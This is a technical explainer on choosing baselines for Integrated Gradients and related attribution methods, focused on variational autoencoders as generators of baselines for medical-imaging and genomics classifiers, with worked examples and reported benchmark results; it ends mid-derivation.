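# Generative models as a source of baselines for explaining classifier decisions

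## Attribution against a baseline, and how a variational autoencoder works

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's blood-test results, and returns a score for each of several classes. When the classifier is a deep neural network, nobody can read the reasons for a score off its millions of weights. One response to this problem is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (each pixel or blood test) a number for how much it contributed to the score, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For images, people usually display these numbers as a heatmap over the picture.

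Many attribution methods compare a classifier's output on an input with its output on a second input, the baseline, and divide the difference among the features. Users normally choose the baseline by hand, and in computer vision they usually choose an all-black image. A more recent alternative is to produce the baseline with a generative model, which learns from examples to make new data of the same kind. For instance, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier's diagnosis by comparing a patient's scan with a synthetic healthy version of the same scan. One of the two generative models it uses is a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type most closely tied to generating baselines.

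### Why importance needs a point of comparison

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from how people assign blame. Someone who blames ice for a car crash is comparing the icy road with the same road without ice. It is less clear what "without" means for a neural network, because the network needs a value for every pixel and has no setting for "pixel absent". The comparison therefore uses a baseline, which is a complete input that stands for the absence of whatever the user wants to explain.

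Attribution by the gradient alone, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes a little, needs no baseline, but it can miss a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for an output of 1. Real networks also flatten out, an effect known as saturation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded images in from a baseline and fed each step to Inception V4, an image classifier. The score for the correct class rose steeply while the image was still faint, and then barely changed.

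Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and f for the classifier's score for one class. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is therefore ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum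 over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The attributions always add up to the gap between the two outputs:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) be the classifier's output at position α on the line. The chain rule gives g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Practitioners also use completeness to check their calculations. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

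The proof also works for paths that aren't straight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, show that any smooth path from baseline to input yields the same total, because the total depends only on the two endpoints. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, describe the choice of path as zero-sum, because bending the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit from some features to others. If the features don't interact, so that f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, every path gives the same attributions. The usual reason for preferring the straight line is a theorem by Sundararajan and colleagues, which shows that it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

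A user of IG chooses both a baseline and a path, and the two choices are easy to confuse. The baseline determines the total to be attributed, and the path determines how that total is divided among the features. Because the straight-line path starts at the baseline, changing the baseline tends to change the division too.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with about the smallest example that has an interaction in it, f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is just x₂. If the baseline is (a, b), then x₂ runs evenly from b to 1 along the line, so its average is (1 + b)/2, and x₁ receives (1 − a)(1 + b)/2. By the same reasoning x₂ receives (1 − b)(1 + a)/2. Three baselines give three rather different accounts of one prediction:

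| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to explain | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the two features share the attribution. With (1, 0), the first feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, so the factor in front of its integral is zero and x₂ receives all the attribution. The baseline (0.8, 0.2) already produces an output of 0.16, which leaves 0.84 to explain, and most of that goes to x₂ because it changes more between the baseline and the input. All three attributions are valid. Someone would choose (0, 0) to find out why the output is 1 when it would be 0 with both features off, or (1, 0) if they take x₁ for granted.

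Changing the path while keeping the baseline at (0, 0) can also change the attributions. Suppose x₁ rises to 1 first, and then x₂ does. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0. The output then rises to 1 as x₂ rises, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1. The total is the same as on the straight line, where each input gets half.

### Baselines that people pick by hand

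Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a good baseline. The classifier's score on it should be close to zero, because then f(x) − f(x′) is nearly f(x) and one can treat the attributions as a division of the score itself. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. They added this condition because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, carefully designed changes that fool a classifier. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as a baseline for explaining the classifier's decision on a picture of an elephant. It would meet the first condition, but the attributions could contain artefacts of the tampering. This was a contrived case in 2017, but the warning matters much more when an optimiser produces the baseline using the classifier's own gradients.

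A black image meets both conditions for most object classifiers, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought that it also showed edges more cleanly than a noise baseline did. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula is zero wherever the input is black, so black pixels get zero attribution however the classifier uses them. Sturmfels and colleagues show an attribution map for a killer whale in which the black parts of the whale stay dark. They also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient has a reading of 0. Against a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though that reading would be fatal.

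Geiger and colleagues found real data with the same structure as the blood-sugar thought experiment. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus, and in some disorders the sign of disease is the absence of normal pressure waves. The diseased stretch then has values close to the baseline of zero, so IG suppresses the region a doctor would want to see. A collapsed lung on a chest X-ray can raise the same difficulty, since the radiologist may be looking for a missing boundary.

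Changing the baseline's colour doesn't help much, because a white baseline gives no attribution to white pixels and a grey one gives none to grey pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues tried a baseline that sets each pixel as far as possible from its value in the input, so that every pixel differs from the baseline. But such an image resembles a harsh negative of the original and is full of information about it, so it is hard to see how it could represent absence.

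A blurred copy of the input seems more natural, since people do think of blur as missing information. Here the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large where a pixel differs from its neighbours and small where it resembles them. Edges and fine texture therefore collect credit, and smooth areas collect little, even if the classifier depends on the smooth areas. (The same bias will turn up again in VAEs, for a reason that has nothing to do with anyone choosing to blur.)

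Random noise doesn't favour any colour. But in any one noise image, some pixels happen to be close to the input's values and lose their credit, which leaves speckle in the map. Averaging over many noise images removes most of the speckle. The other complaint about noise is that it looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Geiger and colleagues argue that gradients may be unreliable on such images, and they include blurred and black baselines in this criticism.

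Another possible baseline is the average of the dataset. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean image is a uniform grey, which brings back the problem of constant colours. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work on weather and climate models, write in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a baseline usefully forces users to declare what they are comparing with, but warn that the mean of many atmospheric states may be a state that never occurs. A climatological mean for the day, a reference forecast or another member of the forecast ensemble might each serve better, depending on what the forecaster wants to know. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2023) proposes another uniform baseline, arguing that a baseline should be uninformative, which is close to the original argument for black.

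### Expected Gradients

If every single baseline has a blind spot, one can use many and average. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data and call the result Expected Gradients:

EGᵢ = average, over training examples x′ and positions α between 0 and 1, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

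In practice, one picks a random training example and a random point on the line between it and the input, computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the input and the example, and repeats. Completeness still holds in an altered form, with the attributions now adding up to f(x) minus the classifier's average output over the training data. "Missing" now means that the pixel could have had any of the values it takes in real images, rather than that it is black.

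Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to run during training, where a single draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps. They also compared Expected Gradients with plain IG on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data. Expected Gradients scored better on 17, mostly by a few per cent or less (3.73 against 3.67 on the first, for example).

Sturmfels and colleagues found that the method needs more samples than IG before the attributions add up properly, since it has to average over images as well as positions. The more serious objection is that the baselines are unrelated to the input. Each baseline is a real image, but the method takes gradients at points between it and the input, and the point halfway between two patients' chest X-rays looks like a double exposure with two sets of ribs. Geiger and colleagues think unrelated baselines do the most harm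 when the disease is a subtle change in otherwise normal tissue, because the differences between two people's anatomy swamp it.

The choice of baseline matters even to someone who only wants a heatmap. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, describes the explanations from different baselines as qualitatively different. It groups the existing remedies into averaging over baselines, building sets of them, and weighting the candidates. With these remedies, the choice is still arbitrary but involves more images. A generative model can instead provide a baseline that resembles real data and is related to the particular input.

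### The data manifold

An image of 512 × 512 grey pixels is a point in a space of 262,144 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs, X-rays and handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of it. Researchers commonly assume that this part lies close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, because a few factors (the pose of the patient, the size of the heart, the exposure) account for most of the variation. That surface is called the data manifold. An input near it is on-manifold and an input far from it is off-manifold. In the x₁·x₂ example, if the two features are always equal in real data, the manifold is the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, so the baseline (0, 0) is on it and (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) are off it. This matters for attribution because training constrains the classifier only near the data. Elsewhere the classifier extrapolates, and its gradients there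 may be a poor guide to how it handles real inputs. A manifold can curve, so even the straight line between two real images may leave it, as the double-exposed X-ray does. For natural images, the manifold's existence is an assumption and nobody can write a formula for it, so an image's distance from it has to be measured indirectly.

### How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder learns to approximate such a surface from examples. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced it in 2013. Its two neural networks train together. An encoder E turns an input x into a short vector z, the latent code, and a decoder D turns a code back into an input. The code might hold a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, while the scan has 262,144 pixels. The code is too small to hold a full copy of the image, so training favours codes that record whatever helps most in rebuilding it.

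An ordinary autoencoder stops there. The variational kind adds randomness. For each input the encoder returns a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every coordinate j of the code, and training draws the code from the resulting bell curve:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ × εⱼ, with εⱼ drawn from a standard normal distribution

Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ and adjust the encoder. During training, the decoder has to rebuild x from any code in a small cloud around μ. Nearby codes therefore come to decode to similar images, so moving through the latent space produces sensible images along the way. After training, people generally compute the reconstruction D(E(x)) by passing only the mean to the decoder.

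The third component is the prior, p(z), a distribution over codes that the designer fixes in advance. It is nearly always a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The model generates data by drawing a code from the prior and passing it through the decoder.

Ideally one would train the recipe to make the real data as probable as possible, that is, to maximise log p(x) over the training examples. Computing p(x) means integrating over every code that might have produced x, which is infeasible for a neural network decoder. The VAE maximises a lower bound in its place. With q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution over codes,

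log p(x) ≥ average over z from q(z|x) of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a KL divergence, from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of codes given x, so the right side can never exceed the left, and an encoder closer to that true distribution gives a tighter bound.

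Suppose the decoder's output is the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed variance s² for each pixel. Up to a constant, maximising the bound is then the same as minimising, on average over the random draws,

loss = ‖x − D(z)‖² / (2s²) + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The first term is the reconstruction term, the squared difference between the input and its decoded version. The second is the KL term, written out for normal distributions, which penalizes the encoder for recording information about the input. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to this term, but if it has those values for every input, it carries no information about any of them. A coordinate that records something specific about the input, say with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8. Recording a detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL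 term.

The balance between the terms depends on s², or on an explicit weight that many designers put on the KL term. If the KL term has too little weight, reconstructions are sharp, but the codes of different images form separate clusters, and points between the clusters decode to meaningless images. Too much weight makes the encoder return nearly the same distribution for every input, and the decoder then produces nearly the same average image each time.

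When the reconstruction and KL terms are well balanced, decoding a z drawn from the standard normal should produce something that looks like a new member of the dataset, though it doesn't always. The KL term pulls each input's distribution towards the prior, but the codes for the whole training set rarely cover the prior without leaving some regions sparse. A z drawn from a sparse region can decode to something unlike any real image. The decoder can also produce only what it has learned to, so its outputs form at best an estimate of the data manifold.

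VAE images are usually blurry because of the squared error in the training loss. For example, a pixel at the edge of a rib might be black (0) in half of the scans that share roughly the same code and white (1) in the other half, because the code is too small to store the rib's exact position. An output of 0 or 1 is wrong half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5, while an output of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards grey, which blurs the edge. The random noise in the code makes this worse because the decoder has to use one output for many similar inputs. Coarse structure survives, but hair, film grain and fine vessels are mostly lost.

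This defect also affects attribution. If a decoded image serves as the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) includes the reconstruction error x − D(E(x)) as well as the difference the user meant to study. IG will then assign attribution to any texture the VAE failed to reproduce, if the classifier is sensitive to it. A VAE baseline can therefore have the same fault as a blurred one.

### Measures of a good attribution

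An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually uses, which may not be what a person would point to. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with altered images of handwritten digits, in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct label. An edge detector traces the digit, which looks like a good explanation, but Expected Gradients highlights the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirms that the network depends on it.

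The most common measures of faithfulness are the deletion and insertion scores. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the standard procedure, which first ranks the pixels by attribution. Deletion starts from the full image, blanks out the highest-ranked pixels step by step, and records the classifier's probability for the class at each step. If the ranking is right, the probability drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better. These scores also depend on a choice of what "blank" means, and a half-erased image may change the classifier's output simply because it looks strange.

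The hand-picked baselines score very differently on these measures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that plain IG on 500 ImageNet images has a DiffID of 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the baseline nearly doubles the score.

In Kavak and Wachinger's results, averaged over three image datasets and two classifiers, IG with a black baseline scores 0.264 on deletion and 0.277 on insertion, a difference of about 0.01. Expected Gradients, which uses real training images as baselines, scores 0.174 and 0.372. A single image of Gaussian noise, clipped to the valid range, scores 0.127 and 0.347, and an average over 16 such images scores 0.090 and 0.458. Averaged noise therefore does better than training images on both metrics, despite concerns that noise is off-manifold. Beating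 a black baseline is an easy test for a generated baseline. Averaged noise is a more demanding comparison and takes almost no computation to produce.

Overlap with a marked region, or localisation, is a different kind of measure. People outline the relevant part of the image, such as the animal or the lesion, and the score is how far the attribution falls inside the outline. There are several versions. The pointing game checks only whether the single highest-scoring pixel is inside. Geiger and colleagues also treat the attribution map as a detector for the outlined pixels and compute the area under its precision–recall curve, and they report the share of total attribution that falls outside the outline. That last figure, for the standard baselines on their three medical datasets, is as follows (lower is better):

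| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

No hand-picked baseline does best on all three datasets. Expected Gradients does best on manometry, blur on chest X-rays and black on brain scans. On manometry and chest X-rays, more than four fifths of the attribution falls outside the medically relevant region with every one of these baselines. Noise ranks last on two of the three datasets, although it did so well on deletion and insertion with Kavak and Wachinger's photographs. The two studies use different images and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a ranking of baselines may not carry over from one setting to another.

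The last test is much less demanding. It checks whether the attribution changes when the classifier's trained weights are replaced with random ones. If the map looks the same, it can't reveal much about what the classifier learned. Sarpong and Commey report that in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, IG passes this test, while guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, fails it. Kavak and Wachinger run a related check, keeping the weights but changing the class being explained. On a scale where 1 means an identical map, guided backpropagation scores 0.98 and black-baseline IG scores 0.61. Guided backpropagation also places its highest-scoring pixel inside the outlined object 84% of the time, compared with 71% for IG.

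## Baselines decoded without consulting the classifier

The easiest way to get a baseline from a trained VAE is to choose a latent code by a fixed rule and decode it. One can use the code of all zeros, the median code of a reference class such as healthy patients, or many codes drawn from the prior, averaging the resulting attributions. A fourth option is to encode and decode the input with a VAE trained only on the reference class. None of these methods uses the classifier, so its gradients can't steer the decoder towards the kind of tampered baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. The same VAE can also provide baselines for any number of classifiers for the same kind of data.

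Geiger and colleagues use the term semantic missingness for three conditions on a baseline in medical imaging. The baseline should give the classifier almost no evidence for the class, lie on the data manifold, and be close to the input. The four rules meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Why a plain reconstruction is a poor baseline

An image that is realistic and close to the input is still a poor baseline if the classifier gives both nearly the same score. For example, the input's own reconstruction, D(E(x)), from a VAE trained on all the classes together resembles the input and looks about as realistic as any image the VAE can produce. But a VAE trained on healthy and diseased lungs learns to reproduce disease, because leaving it out would raise the reconstruction term of the loss. The reconstruction of a diseased lung is therefore a slightly blurry diseased lung, and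 the classifier gives it nearly the same score. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses a VAE to find the pixels that make a classifier unsure, and reports no significant difference in the classifier's scores between images and their reconstructions.

If the classifier gives the VAE's reconstruction almost the same score as the input, completeness means the attributions sum to nearly zero. Individual attributions can still be large, since positive and negative values can cancel. If the plotting software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, this one will look as vivid as any other and will mark the places where the VAE lost an edge or some texture.

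Sometimes the score does fall after reconstruction, which shows that the classifier depends on fine detail the VAE can't reproduce. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why the classifier called the patient ill rather than healthy. The reconstruction also fails Sundararajan and colleagues' older requirement that a baseline carry no signal, since it keeps nearly all of the input's signal.

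### Reconstruction error and intended change

The VAE's losses affect every decoded baseline to some extent. Write x̂ for the reconstruction D(E(x)) and x′ for the baseline. Then

x − x′ = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − x′)

The first bracket is the reconstruction error. The second is the intended change. It is the difference between two outputs of the same decoder, so the decoder's blur appears in both and largely cancels.

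A linear classifier makes the consequence easy to see, because its gradient is the same everywhere and IG reduces to weight times change. Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input x | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Baseline x′ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Intended change | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
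| Attribution | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The classifier scores the input at 5.2 and the baseline at 3.0, and the attributions add up to the difference, 2.2. But the 0.6 for feature 3 comes entirely from reconstruction error. The decoder sets that feature to 0.7 in both the reconstruction and the baseline, so moving from one code to the other didn't change it. Someone reading the heatmap would still think it was the second most important feature. If the reconstruction x̂ were the baseline, the attributions would be 0, 0 and 0.6, all from reconstruction error.

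The same split works for any classifier. If gᵢ is the average gradient for feature i along the line from x′ to x,

IGᵢ = gᵢ × (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) + gᵢ × (x̂ᵢ − x′ᵢ)

It is slightly less clean than in the linear case, because gᵢ comes from a line along which the lost texture and the intended change gradually appear together. It still takes little compute, and it shows how much of a heatmap comes from the VAE.

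One remedy is to explain x̂ in place of x. In the example this gives the desired values, 1.6, 0 and 0. But the map no longer explains the real input, an objection that Geiger and colleagues raise against a method that works entirely on generated images. If the classifier relies on something the VAE discards, the explanation omits that reliance. Anyone who uses this remedy should report the gap f(x) − f(x̂), here 0.6, which measures how much of the classifier's output the explanation leaves out.

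Another option is to add the reconstruction error to the baseline, which becomes x′ + (x − x̂), or (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The input and the baseline now have the same texture, so it cancels. The attributions are again 1.6, 0 and 0, and they explain the real input. But this baseline is no longer an output of the decoder, and it may fall outside the valid range of pixel values. It also adds the input's fine detail to an image with a different shape, so hair or vessels can end up in the wrong place. The baseline also keeps any evidence for the class that is in the fine detail.

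Perez and colleagues keep both endpoints but route the path through the reconstruction, from the baseline to x̂ and then straight to x. This preserves completeness, and the second segment collects the error (0, 0 and 0.6 in the example), so one can report it separately. However, a map that adds the two segments is as contaminated by the error as before, and leaving out the second segment amounts to explaining x̂ instead of x.

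The remaining option is to use a generator that reconstructs better. This requires more data and computation, and the brain scan experiments below show that for some uses of the VAE, a better reconstruction is a worse baseline.

### The zero code and samples from the prior

D(0), the image decoded from the zero code at the centre of the prior, doesn't depict anything in particular. It is fast to compute and needs no labels. It is only loosely the average of the data, because decoders aren't linear and decoding an average code doesn't give an average image. The decoder may also have had little training near zero, because few codes lie close to the centre in high dimensions. Codes drawn from a 64-dimensional standard normal, for example, lie about 8 units from it.

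D(0) is also the same for every input, so explanations that use it, like those that use a black image, miss features whose values match the baseline's. These matches are less systematic than with black, though, because D(0)'s values vary across the image.

To avoid relying on a single fixed baseline, one can draw codes z from the standard normal prior, run IG from each decoded baseline D(z), and average the attributions. This is Expected Gradients with VAE samples in place of training examples, and the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average of f(D(z)). With ten equally common classes and a classifier that outputs probabilities, that average would be around 0.1, so the attributions for a confident prediction would sum to about 0.9. If 40% of the training scans show disease, roughly 40% of the decoded baselines should too, which weakens the contrast with "healthy".

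The advantages over Expected Gradients are mostly practical. A decoder can generate an unlimited number of baselines, and a hospital could share a decoder where it couldn't share patients' scans (though generative models sometimes memorise their training data). The drawbacks are blur and the occasional meaningless sample. Neither method produces baselines related to the input, so both fail the third of Geiger and colleagues' conditions.

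How much that failure matters seems to depend on the data. Kavak and Wachinger ran two other types of generator backwards to find the noise image corresponding to each photograph, then shuffled the noise images among the photographs. Shuffling improved deletion scores in every setting they tried, so matching a baseline to its input did not help there. Decoded prior samples would also have to beat the average over plain noise baselines, which ranked first among 15 methods on seven of their nine measures.

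### Enhanced Integrated Gradients

*Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) compares a decoded baseline with several others on a genetics problem. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts up the copy and joins selected pieces, called exons. Brain cells may include an exon that liver cells skip, which is called alternative splicing. The paper's network takes 1,357 numbers, such as exon lengths and counts of the short sequences to which regulatory proteins bind, and predicts how often a mouse tissue includes a given exon. An all-zero baseline makes little sense for these inputs, because no exon has a length of zero.

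The class-agnostic baseline in "Enhanced Integrated Gradients" (Jha et al., 2020) is the decoded zero code, somewhat confusingly named "encoded-zero". The paper describes it as the mean of the autoencoder's training data. This is doubtful for the splicing network, which uses a plain autoencoder with no KL term to pull the codes towards zero.

The class-specific baselines come from a reference class, in this case exons that every tissue includes (constitutive exons). There are four kinds:

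- random members of the class
- the centres of clusters within it, where three to five clusters were enough
- the members closest to the class median
- the members closest to the input, leaving out the very closest in case it is an outlier

Jha and colleagues chose all four baselines in the original feature space, so none of them passes through the decoder, and the zero code is the only test of a generated baseline.

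They combined the baselines with four paths. The first is the usual straight line. The second hops between real training examples, taking the shortest route through a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours. The third is a straight line between the latent codes of baseline and input, which the decoder turns into a curve in feature space. The fourth hops between neighbouring codes and decodes the result. Decoded paths start and end at reconstructions, so Jha and colleagues add short straight segments that connect them to the true baseline and input. (Later methods with latent paths have a section of their own.)

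An added significance test extends the method from explaining single examples to explaining a class. It compares the size of a feature's attributions across the class of interest with their size across a random mixture of examples, and corrects for the number of features tested.

In most of these experiments, Jha and colleagues first trained the autoencoder, then trained a classifier on its latent codes, and then joined the encoder and the classifier into one network. This network receives the input only through the encoder, so it can't respond to anything the encoder discards. Reconstruction error should therefore be less harmful here than with a classifier trained separately on the raw data, which is the more common setup.

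#### Telling a 5 from a 3

The first test used handwritten digits and a VAE as the autoencoder. Jha and colleagues took 300 images of a 5, used a median 3 as the baseline, and averaged the attributions along the straight latent path. The map gives positive attribution to the top left, where a 5 has a stroke and a 3 doesn't, and marks pixels at the top right and bottom left as ones that should be empty. The significance test removes most of the weaker attributions around these regions.

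The same test on a convolutional network without an autoencoder, using the ordinary straight line between images, found similar regions, but they stood out less. A convolutional network built on a convolutional VAE picked out the pixels that should be empty rather better, but neither map looked as good as the first. These comparisons were made by eye, and the classifier changed along with the path, so they can't show which path is better.

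Jha and colleagues also trained new networks to tell a 5 from each of the other digits using only the significant pixels, which made up 8% to 20% of the image. Accuracy was at most 1.44 percentage points lower than with all 784 pixels. Significant pixels also did better than random ones, though neighbouring pixels share so much information that a small subset was always likely to do well.

#### Splicing in the brain

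For splicing, the question was which features make the brain include an exon. Jha and colleagues merged closely related features, which left 781 groups, and counted how many came out as significant:

| Baseline | Straight line | The three other paths |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 24 to 488 |
| Decoded zero code | 73 | 354 to 534 |
| Constitutive exons nearest the median | 621 | similar to the straight line |

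With the zero baseline, the number of groups found depends heavily on the path. The neighbour path through real examples finds 488 groups, the straight latent path 85 and the latent neighbour path 24. On the straight line, the decoded zero code does better than all zeros, but it still improves a lot with a different path. With the median baseline, the choice of path hardly matters. This fits the idea that curved paths mostly compensate for a baseline that is unlike real exons, and that a straight line between two real exons passes through fewer unrealistic points.

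Jha and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list isn't necessarily better, because nobody knows the true list. They offer two checks. The first counts how many features already linked to splicing in the brain appear near the top of each list. The median baseline, with either the straight line or the straight latent path, beat Deep SHAP, a popular attribution method that averages over background examples. The decoded zero code roughly tied with Deep SHAP. However, Jha and colleagues selected the "known" features by testing which ones differ between brain-specific and constitutive exons. The median baseline makes the same comparison, so this check favored it over the zero code.

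For the second check, they retrained a network on only the significant features. Performance levelled off at 70 to 100 groups, and every version that found more than that did about equally well. The check therefore rules out the all-zero baseline on a straight line, which found no significant features, but does little to distinguish the others. Their lists also overlap heavily, with only 4 of the 534 groups shared by the decoded-zero versions missing from the lists of the class-specific baselines.

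Retraining the autoencoder could give a different latent space and so different explanations. Jha and colleagues trained several autoencoders and VAEs, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the sample of data, and compared the distances between training examples in each latent space. The rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, so the distances were fairly stable, but attributions could still vary more than the distances did.

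They recommend the median baseline where there is a natural reference class, and the baseline decoded from the zero latent code where there isn't. Among the paths that curve in input space, they prefer the one that is straight in latent space, which was the most consistent across baselines and took less computation than the neighbour paths. Real exons gave the best results as baselines, and the one generated baseline came second.

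They then applied the method to the liver, using both recommended baselines and all four paths, and the results suggested that a protein called A1CF regulates splicing there. Data from mice without the A1CF gene and maps of where the protein binds to RNA supported this, which is good evidence that the explanations pick up real biology. The evidence doesn't favour either baseline, because they used both together.

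### The median of normal tissue

The same group later computed the median in the latent space instead. Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, collected 13,461 RNA samples, 5,622 from 19 normal tissues and 7,839 from 18 types of tumour. They trained three networks to tell tumour samples from normal ones, one using the activity of 19,657 protein-coding genes, one using 14,257 genes whose RNA doesn't code for protein, and one using 40,147 splice junctions. All three were between 98.5% and 98.8% accurate on held-out samples.

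For the baseline, they encoded the normal samples with a plain autoencoder and took the median of the codes. The path from the baseline to each tumour was a straight line in the original space, so the median had to be mapped back to that space first, presumably by the decoder. They kept the features with consistently high attributions: 1,768 coding genes, 1,763 non-coding genes and 562 splice junctions.

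Most of these genes aren't known cancer genes, and fewer than 2% of them carry a mutation known to drive cancer. Many of the genes with high positive attributions help to process RNA. Known cancer-promoting genes tended to have positive attributions and known tumour suppressors negative ones, which is reassuring, although most of these values were close to zero. Correcting for differences between laboratories with another method produced attributions that had a correlation of 0.90 with the original ones.

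The baseline is harder to assess, because the study doesn't compare it with other baselines. A median over 19 tissues doesn't match any tissue a person could have. A liver tumour differs from it partly by being a tumour and partly by being liver, and IG can attribute the prediction to both differences. Keeping only features that score highly across tumour types should remove much of the attribution to tissue differences, but this filtering wouldn't help someone explain the prediction for one patient.

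The same problem affects latent medians in general. If a class has two distinct groups, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, the median may land in the gap between them and decode to a 7 with half a crossbar. Picking the real example closest to the median avoids this and makes the decoder unnecessary.

### A VAE that has only seen healthy scans

Of the baselines above, only the plain reconstruction depends on the individual input, and it keeps too much of it. Training the VAE on the reference class alone is meant to produce something in between. Ideally, a decoder trained without lesions will replace a lesion with healthy tissue and leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. The result would then meet all three of Geiger and colleagues' conditions.

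Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, used this idea to explain classifiers of retinal scans and brain MRI. Their method, which isn't IG, searches for a mask such that replacing the masked region with the healthy reconstruction changes the classifier's output. The classifier helps determine the mask but not the reconstruction. This gave better results than four established methods. According to a survey, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), blurring also worked fairly well as a replacement, but only for small structures. The survey also describes a retinal classifier that turned out to have learned to distinguish a dataset of patients from a dataset of healthy controls, rather than to detect the disease.

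For such a VAE the earlier split needs a change. The baseline is now the reconstruction, so x − x̂ contains the lesion as well as the blur. With h for the patient's true healthy scan,

x − x̂ = (x − h) + (h − x̂)

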